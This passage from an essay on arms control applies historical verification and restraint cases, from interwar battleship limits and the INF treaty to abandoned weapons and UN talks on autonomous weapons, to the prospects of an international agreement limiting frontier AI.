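Here λ is the chance that a secret program produces a weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a program that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which a cheater would lose, G is what the cheater would gain from the weapon, and k is the cost of the program.

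Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10 and k is 1. If the weapon is worth 30, the watching country needs only an 11% chance of detecting the program. If the weapon is worth 80, it needs a 67% chance. Suppose also that the inspected country can safely allow only enough access for a 50% chance of detection, because with any more its rival would learn enough to attack it successfully. The two countries can then make a deal about the weapon worth 30 but not the one worth 80.

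In the model, no weapon is so tempting that this alone rules out a deal. If inspectors could learn only whether a country was cheating, the two sides could always find a level of inspection that worked.

Coe and Vaynman test the idea on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in plain view, so spies and newspapers could check compliance. They failed to limit aircraft and armies because countries could quickly convert civilian factories and call up conscripts, and because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had.

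Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the office that had hidden the weapons programs also ran his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can verify compliance while limiting what inspectors learn. The United States first asked for inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it couldn't accept them itself. The two sides settled on narrower inspections, which included using a sensor at a missile factory to recognize banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

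Large data centers, like battleships, are hard to hide, because satellites can find them. Their use is harder to verify, as with aircraft production, because the same chips can train a model or serve customers. Verification methods that confirm compliance without exposing a developer's data would serve the same purpose as the missile sensor. It also helps that private companies own most of the data centers, since Coe and Vaynman expect inspections of civilian sites to reveal fewer military secrets. If governments moved frontier AI into military facilities, inspections would become more dangerous and a treaty harder to reach.

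Better inspection helps only if both sides want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open to a deal before enforcement matters. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) doubts that hostile states will ever limit capabilities they consider critical. President Trump's refusal to slow AI down fits this objection better than it fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, because he has rejected the aim itself. But leaders change, and Vaynman's latest book finds that the uncertainty that follows can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*.

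### Technologies that people forgot

The best-known cases may give a misleading picture of how often people hold back technologies. Maas, writing on the forum LessWrong as MMMaas, has collected many lesser-known ones. His list has about 160 candidates, though many need further study. In one case, Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, proposed a weapon 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. In another, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up plans to spread radioactive dust on their enemies.

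Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember new weapons and broken treaties better than abandoned projects. Even when a government dropped a project because of its dangers, later observers often assume it would never have worked.

Looking for cases of restraint can also make restraint seem more common than it is. Engineers drop many projects because they are bad ideas, and a researcher may mistake this for caution. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for gasoline cars as more masculine and better for touring, but poor batteries were surely a large part of it. He acknowledges that motives are often hard to separate. Like the lists of simultaneous discoveries, his list includes only cases that fit, so it can't show how often people held back from a valuable technology.

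People usually find out that a weapon is decisive by building it. If every government had given up on the atomic bomb in 1940, historians might now describe it as an impractical scheme. The lack of a clear case in which governments chose not to build a decisive weapon is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. It is still some evidence, because the great powers have usually pursued the weapons they expected to be decisive.

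AI Impacts looked for cases in which people clearly had something to gain. Besides nuclear power, it studied vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially. It estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for about a thousandth of the cost, yet opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments.

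These examples show that social disapproval can outweigh very large benefits to society. The study's main caveat is that perhaps no one in particular was tempted, because most of the benefits would have gone to the public rather than to whoever paid for the work. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep much of the value they create. The taboo on geoengineering research also held while the field was small. It weakened quickly after the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, and the number of papers rose more than 20-fold in two years. AI already has a vast research literature, and many people have built careers in the field.

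Limits on using a technology can also slow its development. Once countries stopped ordering nuclear plants, builders had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaper. Limits on use would probably slow AI less, since developers can use unreleased models in their own research. Maas adds that past projects were easier to abandon when one institution controlled them and they earned nothing until they were finished. AI has many developers, and they make money from every generation of models.

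### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have tried to restrain one kind of AI, autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2013 the members of a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to discuss them, but they did not agree to start drafting rules until November 21, 2026. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of experts will have until the end of 2028 to write a text. The members will then decide whether it should be binding.

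Many countries supported something stronger. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries had backed a UN resolution on the subject in October. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. But the convention works by consensus among its 128 members. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

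Countries can avoid a veto by negotiating elsewhere. In 1996, governments frustrated with the same convention began separate talks on banning landmines, and they had a treaty 14 months later. It reduced the use of landmines even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. But an agreement on superintelligence without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the frontier developers.

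Great powers can move quickly when they want an agreement. American, Soviet and British diplomats had discussed a nuclear test ban for years without success, but in July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, they agreed on one in less than two weeks. They did so partly by leaving out underground tests, because verifying a ban on those would have required inspections that the Americans and Soviets had failed to agree on.
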